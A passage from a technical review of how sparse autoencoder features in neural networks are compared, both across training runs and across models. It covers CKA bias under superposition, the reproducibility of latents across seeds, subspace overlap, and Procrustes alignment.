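- **Numerator.** tr(G_a G_b) is the sum of the squared entries of A_b A_aᵀ. This matrix has m² entries, and each is a sum of n products of independent numbers, with an average square of n. The total is m²n.
- **Denominator.** tr(G_a²) is the sum of the squared entries of A_a A_aᵀ. The m(m − 1) entries off the diagonal again have an average square of n. Each of the m diagonal entries is a sum of n squares, and its average square is n(n − 1 + μ₄), where μ₄ is the average fourth power of an entry of A. The total is mn(m + n − 2 + μ₄), and it is the same for system b.

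Dividing gives

CKA ≈ m / (m + n − 2 + μ₄)

For normally distributed entries, μ₄ is 3, so the value is m/(m + n + 1). Leaving out μ₄ gives the simpler m/(m + n − 2), which is almost the same for large systems. If m is much smaller than n, both are close to m/n.

For example, take n = 1,000 features with at most k = 16 active at once. According to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, we can recover the features from a random encoding with m dimensions once m exceeds some constant times k ln(n/k). Here k ln(n/k) is 66. With 66 dimensions, two systems with identical features have a CKA of 66/1,067, or about 0.06. With five times as many dimensions (331), their CKA is still only 0.25. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, which averaged over 200 pairs of random encodings for each size, CKA closely followed the predicted curve.

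The other measures also miss the shared features. The rows of A_a and A_b span random m-dimensional subspaces of the n-dimensional space of feature strengths, so the mean squared canonical correlation is m/n, or 0.07 in the example with 66 dimensions. Cosine similarity and principal angles would need a Procrustes rotation first, but a rotation doesn't change either system's G, so it can't make the two sets of directions coincide.

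How far this applies to real networks depends mainly on whether feature directions are independent across networks. McCann's retrained copies of Pythia-70m differed by roughly a rotation, which would leave G and CKA nearly unchanged. Real features also differ greatly in variance, so a few shared high-variance features can keep CKA high.

### Pairs that share fewer features can score higher

A measure that is too low for everyone could still rank pairs of systems correctly. Liu and colleagues tested this with systems of 1,000 features each that shared only some of them. Features that only one system contains add nothing to the numerator, so the same calculation gives

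CKA ≈ u √(r_a r_b), where r = m / (m + 1,001)

Here u is the fraction of features that the systems share, and each system has its own m.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 features are active at once, which makes k ln(n/k) equal to 150. Two systems that share all their features, one with 449 dimensions and the other with 150, have a CKA of 0.20. Two systems that share only 70% of their features, but both have 449 dimensions, have a CKA of 0.22. The second pair scores higher despite having less in common because it compresses its features less. Liu and colleagues found such reversals at every level of sparsity they simulated.

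They suggest that this could help explain why larger models tend to have higher CKA with each other. If larger models pack their features less tightly, their CKA would be higher even if they shared no more features than smaller models do. Unlike the bias from having too few inputs, this effect remains with unlimited data, so debiasing and shuffled baselines don't remove it.

### Comparing recovered codes instead

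If we could recover the feature strengths exactly from both systems, the two sets of codes would be identical apart from the order of the latents, and CKA between them would be 1. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) proves the same for a score that pairs the neurons of two networks one to one and averages the correlation between paired neurons. When computed on the neurons themselves, this score can be low even if both networks contain the same features. If one neuron responds to a single feature and its partner responds equally to that feature and two others, their correlation is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58.

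To test whether the approximate feature recovery of actual SAEs is good enough, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks from different seeds to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons, then trained a TopK SAE with 64 latents on each network. Comparing SAE codes instead of neurons raised the matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8. The 8-neuron networks had fewer features in common, which may explain the drop. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all 64 features, but the score for their codes was still below 1.

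For image classifiers trained from different seeds, the codes scored higher than the neurons at both tested layers of a vision transformer and at the deeper of two tested layers in a ResNet50, but lower at the ResNet's middle layer. With linear regression, predicting one network's codes from the other's was less accurate than predicting neurons from neurons in every case except the 32-neuron toy networks. Longon and colleagues suspect this is because the reconstruction errors of the two SAEs add up. Using one network's codes to predict the other's neurons generally improved the prediction.

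In their test on pretrained networks, Liu and colleagues used 630 pairs of layers from the image models DINO and CLIP. For each pair, they trained two SAEs together and required each model's code to reconstruct the activations of both models. They then measured how well a linear regression on the codes predicted activations for 10,000 new images. Because the joint training favors a common code, this test can't show whether separately trained SAEs would find the same features. It also doesn't measure CKA between codes or include a language model. Bangachev and colleagues found that image and text models' codes often agree more than their embeddings do. This is more direct evidence because it compares codes, but the true features of those models are also unknown.

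### Whether agreement between runs implies correctness

Synthetic data also allow a test of whether dictionaries that agree between runs are correct. Song and colleagues' PW-MCC is the average absolute cosine between two runs' decoder directions after Hungarian matching. They also computed GT-MCC, which compares a learned dictionary with the true one in the same way. Wang and colleagues made the same two comparisons without taking absolute values. The table shows the mean matched cosines:

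| Study | Type of SAE | True features | Latents | Cosine with true features | Cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | TopK | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | About the same |
| Song and colleagues | TopK | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Song and colleagues | TopK | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Wang and colleagues | TopK | 100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Wang and colleagues | Ordered | 100 | 100 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

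With 16 true features and 16 latents, the two scores rose together during training and ended at similar values. Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs had an advantage because the number of active latents always matched the true number of active features. A standard SAE with a sparsity penalty scored only 0.63 against the true features, which is close to chance. In this eight-dimensional space, the highest absolute cosine between a random direction and 16 others averages about 0.68, and one-to-one matching lowers that only somewhat.

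When the SAE had twice as many latents as there were true features, it recovered the features well, but the runs agreed less. Song and colleagues explain that several latents can be good matches for one true feature, so different runs learn different sets of latents. GT-MCC also averages over only the 80 latents paired with a true feature, while PW-MCC averages over all 160. If 80 latents matched across runs at 0.95 and the other 80 averaged 0.59, the mean would be 0.77. An SAE can therefore recover the true features well and still have a fairly low PW-MCC.

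The scores of 0.75 and 0.60 are only slightly above what random directions would give. In the 20-dimensional activation space, a random direction's best absolute cosine averages 0.67 with 800 other directions and 0.56 with 80. Most of the gap between the two scores could therefore come from there being 800 true features to match but only 80 latents.

Song and colleagues conclude from their experiments that PW-MCC is a practical lower bound on how well an SAE has found the true features. This should hold when the latents' errors are unrelated, because two latents that each have cosine c with the same true direction then have a cosine of about c² with each other, which is lower than c. The bound can fail when both latents have the same error, because their cosine with each other is then 1, however small c is.

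Wang and colleagues' ordinary TopK SAEs are a counterexample to the lower bound. The data came from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with 5 features active at a time and some features far more common than others. The dictionary easily satisfied the spark condition, yet across ten seeds the SAEs resembled each other more than they resembled the true features, probably because they shared errors. Wang and colleagues' ordered SAEs, which learn to reconstruct activations from the earlier latents alone as well as from the full set, recovered the features much better and showed the opposite pattern. Ranking the four designs tested by agreement between runs correctly placed the ordered SAEs first, but it placed the ordinary SAEs second, even though they were practically tied for last in how well they matched the true features.

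Runs can share an error that is undetectable from the data. For example, if two perpendicular features always occur together at equal strength, every run can learn the direction of their sum, which has a cosine of only 0.71 with each true feature.

Agreement between runs can also change while recovery of the true features stays the same. Song and colleagues divided their 800 features into groups and allowed only features from the same group to occur together. Going from one group to 100 raised the cosine similarity between runs from 0.62 to 0.67, but the similarity to the true features stayed at about 0.74. In other experiments, they made some groups much more common than others. A disproportionate share of the SAEs' latents then represented the common groups, and the SAEs recovered those features better. Latents that fired often also matched better across runs. An average over all latents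 can therefore hide poor recovery of rare features.

Low agreement between two runs limits how accurate both can be. If matched latents are 60 degrees apart, at least one must be 30 degrees or more from the true direction, so its cosine similarity with that direction is at most 0.87. High agreement doesn't show that either latent is accurate, because both can deviate from the true direction in the same way.

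## Dictionaries trained again on the same model

On a real language model, researchers can still measure agreement between runs by training a second SAE on the same layer. The two dictionaries share coordinates, so their agreement serves as the reference point for comparisons between models. A match rate of 40% of latents across two models would suggest a large difference if retraining on one model gave 90%, but hardly any if it gave 42%.

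### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares pairs of TopK SAEs trained on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160m. Both SAEs in a pair had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7.

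By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. On a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, the figure was 30%. Latents with the same partner in both matchings had an average cosine of 0.72, and the others averaged 0.33. Evenly spread random directions would average about 0.15 in Pythia-160m's 768 dimensions. The poorly matched latents are therefore probably not just random directions, although trained directions are less evenly spread than this comparison assumes.

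Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160m. About 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would have no match in any of the eight. Some latents must therefore be much less reproducible than others.

A latent without a counterpart in another run can still have a clear meaning. One such latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict fairly accurately from this description where it would be active. Its cosine similarity with the latent it was matched to in the other run was only 0.10. On average, though, latents that appeared in more runs were easier to explain.

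### Reappearance across 96 runs

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated a separate reappearance rate for each latent. Their 96 SAEs were trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with that latent's own was at least 0.7.

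On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs), and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Hungarian matching selected almost the same latents as best match.

An average rate of 0.75 means that, on average, about 75% of latents have a match in another run, compared with 42% on Pythia-160m. The two studies used different models and kinds of layer, and Gerasimov and colleagues didn't require the encoders to match. But results can differ almost as much on one model. At the neighbouring layer of GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found matches for only 47% of live latents at the same threshold. They trained SAEs with 3,072 latents on 5 million activations rather than a billion. A comparison between models therefore needs a retraining rate from the same training recipe rather than a published figure for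 the same model.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents in their study were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and the stable ones on 0.44%. To test how much each group matters, they removed random latents of one type or the other from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which more than made up for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable latents still had much less effect on both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions.

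Unstable latents often activated on fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often activated on phrases, grammatical roles or topics. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 correctly identified which group an explanation came from 88% of the time.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of these latents were stable, so the high agreement on the trained model depends on what the model has learned. Automatic explanations of the random model's latents could still score highly, so a convincing explanation is not evidence that a latent will reappear.

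### Different directions in the same subspace

An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of many ways to describe something that every run finds. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the second possibility by comparing subspaces. They took the span of the top r singular directions of one run's unstable latents and measured how much of the squared length of another run's unstable directions lay in it. The span captured almost as much as the second run's own top r singular directions did.

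A random r-dimensional subspace would capture r/d of the squared length, so a high value at large r means little. The closeness of the two curves across different values of r is more informative. A separate test showed that unstable latents occupy similar regions in different runs. A linear classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable latents from their decoder directions worked almost equally well on other runs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every latent unstable.

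Two runs can have low cosine similarity and high subspace overlap because many different sets of directions can span the same subspace. Suppose the unstable latents of both runs span the same 450-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and each run has 1,600 of these latents, pointing in random directions within it. The principal angles between the two spans are all zero, but a latent's highest cosine similarity with any of the other run's unstable latents averages only about 0.16.

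Delisle and Tan show how this can happen with just two latents. Let v be the direction that holds most of the activation variance, and let u be a unit vector perpendicular to it. One SAE could have the decoder directions

0.5 v + 0.87 u and 0.5 v − 0.87 u

When both latents are active at strength 1, the parts along u cancel and the sum is v. A second SAE could do the same with another vector, u′, that is also perpendicular to v. If u and u′ are perpendicular to each other, each latent in one SAE has a cosine of 0.5² = 0.25 with each latent in the other. Both SAEs reconstruct v exactly, but no latents match at a cosine threshold of 0.7. The planes they span share the line through v, so one principal angle is zero and the other is 90 degrees.

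In Delisle and Tan's ten dictionaries, at most 2.6% of the latents partly aligned with the dominant direction had a match in another run. The partly aligned latents made up only about 1% of live latents, but removing one could do unusual damage because parts that had cancelled each other out no longer did. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents whose removal hurt predictions most had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50.

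The apparent conflict with the finding that unstable latents matter little may come from which latents each study tested. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents at random, while Delisle and Tan looked at the 50 most damaging ones. Delisle and Tan also found that, across all latents, more important ones were slightly more reproducible.

### A synthetic model of unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues also reproduced the pattern with known features. They made 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, of which 80 could point anywhere and 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight of these directions. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, but the subspaces they spanned were clearly more similar across runs than expected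 by chance.

Either few of the SAEs' latents lay in the plane or, more likely, many pointed partly out of it. If the SAEs had simply spread many latents over the plane in different orientations, most of those latents would have had matches. At a threshold of 0.7, a random direction in the plane has a 25% chance of matching a given latent there, and ten random directions have a 95% chance of including at least one match.

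The data contained more information about the 20 features than the SAEs had extracted. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations where exactly one unstable latent was active, added that latent's contribution to the reconstruction error, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were closer to the true directions than the original latents. This method required knowing how many features to look for, which is not possible in a language model.

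In the synthetic model, features confined to a small subspace are enough to produce unstable latents. This doesn't show that all unstable latents in GPT-2 arise this way, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it does.

### Principal angles with and without the chance level

Delisle and Tan selected live latents whose squared cosine with the dominant direction was more than five times the median. They then measured the principal angles between the span of these latents in one run and the spans in four others. The last column, calculated here from their figures, rescales the mean squared cosine of these angles so that chance is 0 and complete overlap is 1.

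| Model | Subspace dimensions | Mean squared cosine | Chance level | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 318 of 512 | 0.761 | 0.686 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 486 of 768 | 0.703 | 0.635 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 | 455 of 768 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 of 4,096 | 0.601 | 0.311 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 713 of 2,048 | 0.591 | 0.350 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 585 of 2,304 | 0.548 | 0.272 | 0.38 |
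| Gemma-2-9B | 352 of 3,584 | 0.457 | 0.117 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 of 3,584 | 0.358 | 0.041 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 of 4,096 | 0.274 | 0.029 | 0.25 |

The raw scores overstate how reproducible GPT-2's subspace is compared with Qwen's. GPT-2's selected latents span 59% of its activation space, so unrelated subspaces of that size would score 0.592, only slightly below the measured 0.683. Qwen's score of 0.358 is almost nine times its chance level. The three models with the highest raw scores have the three lowest rescaled scores.

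GPT-2's low rescaled score may be partly due to the selection rule. About 13% of random directions would pass the cutoff, and 15% of GPT-2's live latents passed it, so the selected set probably contains many latents that have little to do with the dominant direction.

The rule also makes some overlap more likely, because it selects latents aligned with the same direction in every run. But one fully shared dimension would raise Qwen's mean by at most 1/141, or 0.007, and Qwen's score exceeds chance by 0.317. That is about as much as 45 shared dimensions would add, though it doesn't show that 45 individual features recur. It is strong evidence that the subspaces are related, although unevenly spread decoder directions may raise the true chance level.

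### Sparsity, width and training time

Several training choices change how well two runs agree. Gerasimov and colleagues compared different types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
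| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold that its encoder output must exceed before the latent activates. Standard ReLU dictionaries agreed most across runs but had the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU explained as much variance as the largest TopK setting and had fewer unstable latents, so higher agreement doesn't always require worse reconstruction.

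For TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents (a larger k) lowered agreement here and in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found the same on Pythia-70m in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Across three runs with different seeds, 64% of latents had a match in both other runs at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of latents were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable.

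The effect of width is less consistent. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable fraction fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

Longer training raises agreement up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training set from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable fraction fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, so the remaining instability doesn't seem to come from stopping training too soon.

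However, they built a more reproducible dictionary by combining runs. They pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. This method still requires retraining, because it takes several runs to identify the reproducible latents.

### Penalties on activations and weights

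Penalizing activation strength may also raise agreement. In the two-latent example, reconstructing v with two partly aligned latents takes a total activation of 2, while a single latent along v needs 1. A TopK SAE has no penalty on activation strength, so both solutions are equally good. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. The share of the 50 most important latents with a match in another run rose from 6% to 95%, while reconstruction and the number of active latents hardly changed. Across the whole dictionary, the share rose only from 46% to 57%.

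Much stronger penalties can make nearly all latents match, but the resulting dictionaries are much sparser and leave more variance unexplained. On Pythia-1.4B, the strongest penalty raised the share of matched latents across the dictionary from 63% to 93%. The average number of active latents fell from 64 to 8, and the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction rose from 23% to 54%.

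Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalised large weights instead. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and added a small multiple of the squared weights to the training loss. Because the decoder directions had fixed length, the penalty affected only the encoder. The mean maximum cosine between runs, taken over live latents and ignoring sign, rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. The share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which requires both encoders and decoders to match, rose from under 2% to about 35%.

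The penalty also killed most latents, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 in the SAEs with 40 active latents per token. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from this smaller size, but they did not train an unpenalised SAE with about 1,700 latents to check. Chance can't explain the increase, because the average best absolute cosine between random directions would fall slightly, from 0.18 to 0.16, as the dictionary shrank.

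Their unpenalised SAEs are also a poor guide to how reproducible Pythia-70M's features are. Fewer than 10% of latents had a cosine above 0.7 with a latent in another run. Lim and colleagues, who also used no weight penalty, found that 64% of latents on the same layer matched in both other runs. They used 8,192 latents, 64 active at a time, and an extra training loss that revives dead latents. The difference in match rates between the two recipes was larger than the improvement from the weight penalty.

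### Crowded directions

Lim and colleagues also asked whether one run is enough to predict which latents will reappear. For each latent they measured crowding, the average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave room for many equally good sets of directions. Crowding alone ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency. Combining six measurements from a single run raised the figure to 87%.

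A crowded latent might match more often only because the other dictionary has many directions nearby. Lim and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the other dictionary, which preserves its crowding but destroys any correspondence between the two. No pairs then reached 0.7, and crowding no longer predicted which latents had the closest matches. Crowding therefore produces matches only when the two dictionaries are crowded in the same places.

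A match could still mean only that another run has some direction in the same crowded region, not the same feature. Lim and colleagues argue against this because matched latents usually fire on the same tokens. Their evidence covers only latents that match, so unstable latents could still be different descriptions of a shared subspace.

### Different training data

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained all their SAEs on data in the same order. Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes runs easier to match. Delisle and Tan's results suggest that the effect can be small. On GPT-2, 46% of latents matched when every run used the same order and 47% when the order varied. But their SAEs drew repeatedly from the same 5 million activations, so their comparison doesn't show what happens when runs use different text.

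Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different text collections, including one of datasets built from Wikipedia and one that excluded them. The SAEs shared 26–59% of their features, while principal components fitted to the same collections shared a median of 1% and at most 15%. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, however, because both they and a decoder's singular directions can rotate a long way after a small change in the data.

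Peng and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the overlap. They prove that a well-trained dictionary too small to learn every feature will learn the most common ones, provided that representations are sparse sums of fixed features and that the features occur in varied enough combinations. Dictionaries trained on different data should then share the features that are common in both datasets. As predicted, latents that were often active in both datasets were more likely to match.

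The same theory predicts that common features persist as the dictionary grows. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents. These results are for text-embedding models, which represent a whole passage with one vector, and may not hold for the layers of a language model. Retraining on the same text with the same settings would show how much of the disagreement between dictionaries trained on different datasets is due to the data.

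### Directions that stay near their random start

Two runs can also agree because they started from the same weights. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well an SAE can work if its decoder directions hardly move. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, starting from random decoder directions. They fixed these directions in some SAEs, and in others they let each direction move only until its cosine similarity with its starting direction fell to a set limit.

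| Lowest allowed cosine with the starting direction | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| No limit (ordinary training) | 85% |
| 0.80 | 79% |
| 0.90 | 73% |
| 0.95 | 69% |
| 1 (fixed) | 43% |

Suppose two SAEs start from the same decoder, and every direction ends training with a cosine of 0.9 to its starting direction. If the changes in the two runs are unrelated, matching latents have a cosine of about 0.9² = 0.81 with each other. At a threshold of 0.7, the SAEs would count as sharing every latent, although they have only their random starting directions in common. If each direction instead keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 to its start, the average cosine between matching latents could be as low as 0.64. That is below the threshold but far above the chance level of 0.09 for a dictionary of this size.

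Korznikov and colleagues conclude that SAEs can score well without learning meaningful directions. The SAEs with fixed directions support this more clearly than those whose directions could move, because the latter could still partly learn true features. For example, a direction made of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular true feature still has the required cosine of 0.8 with its start. Its cosine with the feature is 0.6, which is far too high to be chance in thousands of dimensions. If two SAEs with different random starts both learned the feature this way, their latents would have a cosine of only about 0.36 with each other. Starting directions that persist through training can therefore raise agreement between runs with the same start and lower it between runs with different starts.

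Ordinary training may also leave directions near their starting points for a while. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of training, most decoder directions in one Gemma-2-2B SAE had barely moved, yet the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. But many latents must move a long way eventually. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on the same layer from different seeds, and 48% of the latents reappeared in nearly every run. If those directions had stayed close to their independent random starts, their best cosines between runs would be only about 0.1.

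The problem affects published SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They suspect this contributed to the high similarity another study found between SAEs on neighbouring layers. Comparing each trained direction with its starting direction would show how much of the starting direction remains, and retraining one of the SAEs from a new seed would show how many of the matches depend on the shared seed.

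## Dictionaries from different models

Separately trained models usually have different coordinates, which can hide even a perfect match between their dictionaries. Suppose model B's activation for every input is model A's activation multiplied by a rotation Q, and an SAE on each model learns exactly the same features. A latent with decoder direction a in A's dictionary then has a counterpart with direction Qa in B's. Averaged over all directions a, the cosine between a and Qa is tr(Q)/d, where tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries and d is the number of dimensions. For a random rotation this average is close to zero, so a latent is typically no closer to its counterpart than to any other latent. With 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, the mean maximum cosine would be about 0.16, which is the chance level.

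Cosine similarity is undefined between feature directions from models of different widths, so researchers align the two activation spaces first or match latents without using their directions.

### Aligning coordinates or matching activations

A Procrustes rotation takes four steps:

1. Run both models on the same tokens and put the activations in matrices X_A and X_B, with one row per token. Subtract each column's mean.
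2. Compute the singular value decomposition X_BᵀX_A = USVᵀ.
3. Set R = UVᵀ. This is the rotation or reflection that brings X_B R as close as possible to X_A in total squared distance.
4. Write each of B's decoder directions as a row, multiply it by R, and compare the result with A's directions.

Step 3 works because rotating activations doesn't change their lengths, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the sum of the dot products between matching rows, tr(RᵀX_BᵀX_A). With R = UVᵀ, this trace equals the sum of the singular values in S, its largest possible value.

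A learned linear map is more flexible than a rotation and can connect spaces of different dimensions. Least squares finds the matrix W that brings X_B W closest to X_A. Chen and colleagues used such a map to transfer a small model's SAE to a large model, then trained the large model's SAE from that starting point, which saved training compute.

Cosines are harder to interpret after a flexible linear map W, fitted by least squares, than after a rotation. A map from 512 into 768 dimensions reaches only a 512-dimensional subspace, which on average contains two thirds of a random direction's squared length. The cosine between such a direction and any mapped latent is therefore at most about √(2/3) = 0.82. Least squares can also create similarity. If two models agree on their first coordinate and are unrelated on their second, W keeps the first and sets the second to zero. After rescaling to length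 one, each of model B's directions becomes (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so latents that had little in common can become identical. A rotation can't do this because it preserves every angle within a dictionary. Passing random directions through the same W would show how much of a score comes from the map.

Matching latents by their activations doesn't require the models to share a coordinate system. The researcher runs both models and their SAEs on the same text, records every latent's activation on every token, and pairs each latent in A with the latent in B that has the highest Pearson correlation with it. The models can have different numbers of dimensions, but they must split text into the same tokens.

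A best correlation is a maximum over thousands of candidates, so it also has a chance level, which is higher when latents are rare. Suppose every latent in both dictionaries is active on three random tokens out of 30,000, always at the same strength. Two latents that are both active on one of the same tokens have a correlation of about 1/3. About ten of 32,768 candidates will share a token with a given latent by chance, so two unrelated dictionaries would have a mean best correlation of about 0.33.

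### A rotation between copies of Pythia-70m

McCann tested Procrustes rotations on the nine copies of Pythia-70m at seven points in the residual stream, with one copy as the reference. The SAEs had eight latents per dimension, or 4,096 in all. The table gives the range across the seven points, averaged over pairs of copies:

| Measurement | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the reference copy's SAE | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
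| Mean correlation of a latent's activations | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

Five copies of a small transformer, trained on bracket matching from different random starting weights, gave the same pattern. Explained variance rose from between −1.53 and −0.58 to at least 0.965. A negative value means that the reconstruction was worse than using the average activation for every input.

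Random noise with the right mean and covariance can nearly match the explained variance, so the correlations are better evidence about individual features. McCann computed them by running the reference copy's SAE on both copies' activations for the same text and correlating each latent's activations in one copy with its activations in the other. The rotation clearly helps, but even at the best point only about half of the latents had a correlation above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.44, a latent's activations in one copy predict only 19% of the variance of its activations in the other.

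McCann concludes that a rotation accounts for all but a small part of the difference between copies. This conclusion fits the activations as a whole better than it fits individual latents. The test also applies one dictionary to two models, so it doesn't show whether an SAE trained on the other copy would have learned the same latents.

### What the distance from the identity shows

McCann argues that R is a uniformly random rotation. One piece of evidence is that its distance from the identity matrix I is almost exactly √(2d), as expected of a random rotation. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

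‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

The distance is therefore √(2d) whenever the trace is zero, whether or not R is random. For example, when d = 512, a matrix that flips the sign of 256 coordinates and leaves the other 256 unchanged is exactly 32 from the identity.

Two further checks make such simple structure unlikely. The distance from R to the nearest reordering of the coordinates was 29.6, about the same as for a random matrix, while for the half-reversed matrix it is 22.6. R's eigenvalues were also spread around the unit circle as a random rotation's would be. However, a highly structured rotation could have the same eigenvalues, because they give the angles through which R turns but not the planes.

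The evidence that two models share features comes from how well the SAE works after the rotation. Even a truly random R would not be evidence of this, because the Procrustes procedure would also return a uniformly random rotation if the models' activations were independent of each other and varied equally in all directions.

### A raw cosine that is too high

McCann also trained SAEs on different copies and compared their decoder directions without any rotation. At intermediate layers, the mean maximum cosine similarity was 0.91–0.93, and at least 99% of latents had a match above 0.5. At the last layer, only 62% did. McCann interprets these results to mean that the decoder directions match across models while the encoders use rotated coordinates, so cosine similarity does not detect the failure to transfer.

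This is hard to reconcile with the rotation. A decoder writes into its own model's activation space, so if the activations rotate, the directions that represent features in them should rotate too and match only at the chance level of 0.16. The directions could agree both before and after the rotation only if one copy's dictionary looked nearly the same after a random rotation, which is impossible with only 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions.

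The figure is also higher than most results for two SAEs on one model, even though training on different models should lower agreement. Jedryszek and Crook's ordinary SAEs on Pythia-70M had a mean maximum cosine of at most 0.32 across seeds, and the SAEs on Llama 3 8B in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* shared only 30% of their latents.

A possible explanation is that all of McCann's SAEs started from the same random decoder and their decoders hardly changed during training. For the mean to be 0.92, each direction would then need a cosine of about √0.92 ≈ 0.96 with its starting direction, a turn of only about 16 degrees. The SAEs were trained on only 65,536 activations, compared with a billion for Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs. A nearly fixed decoder would also explain why the decoders match but the encoders don't, because each encoder would still adapt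 to its own model.

This remains a conjecture, since McCann doesn't report the SAEs' starting weights or the number of training steps. Measuring how far each direction moved during training would test it, as would giving each SAE its own seed. Another test is to recompute the cosines after the Procrustes rotation, which should raise them for directions that represent shared features and lower them to about 0.16 for directions left over from shared starting weights.

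McCann presents the high cosines as a reproduction of earlier results and, in a post about the study, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists five works as reporting values of about 0.9 between models. At least one of those values comes from a different comparison. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) report an average cosine of 0.9 between two SAEs trained on the same one-layer model. To compare different models, they matched latents by activation correlation, a method they took from *Towards Monosemanticity*, which is also on McCann's list.

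### Comparing the arrangement of matched latents

Lan and colleagues asked whether two models arrange their features in the same way, even if the individual directions differ. For example, the directions for "king" and "queen" might be close together in both models. After pairing latents by activation, they put the decoder directions of each pair in the same row of two matrices and compared the matrices with two scores:

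- **SVCCA** keeps only the leading singular directions of each matrix and averages the canonical correlations between them.
- **Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** lists the distances between all pairs of latents within each dictionary and computes the rank correlation between the two lists.

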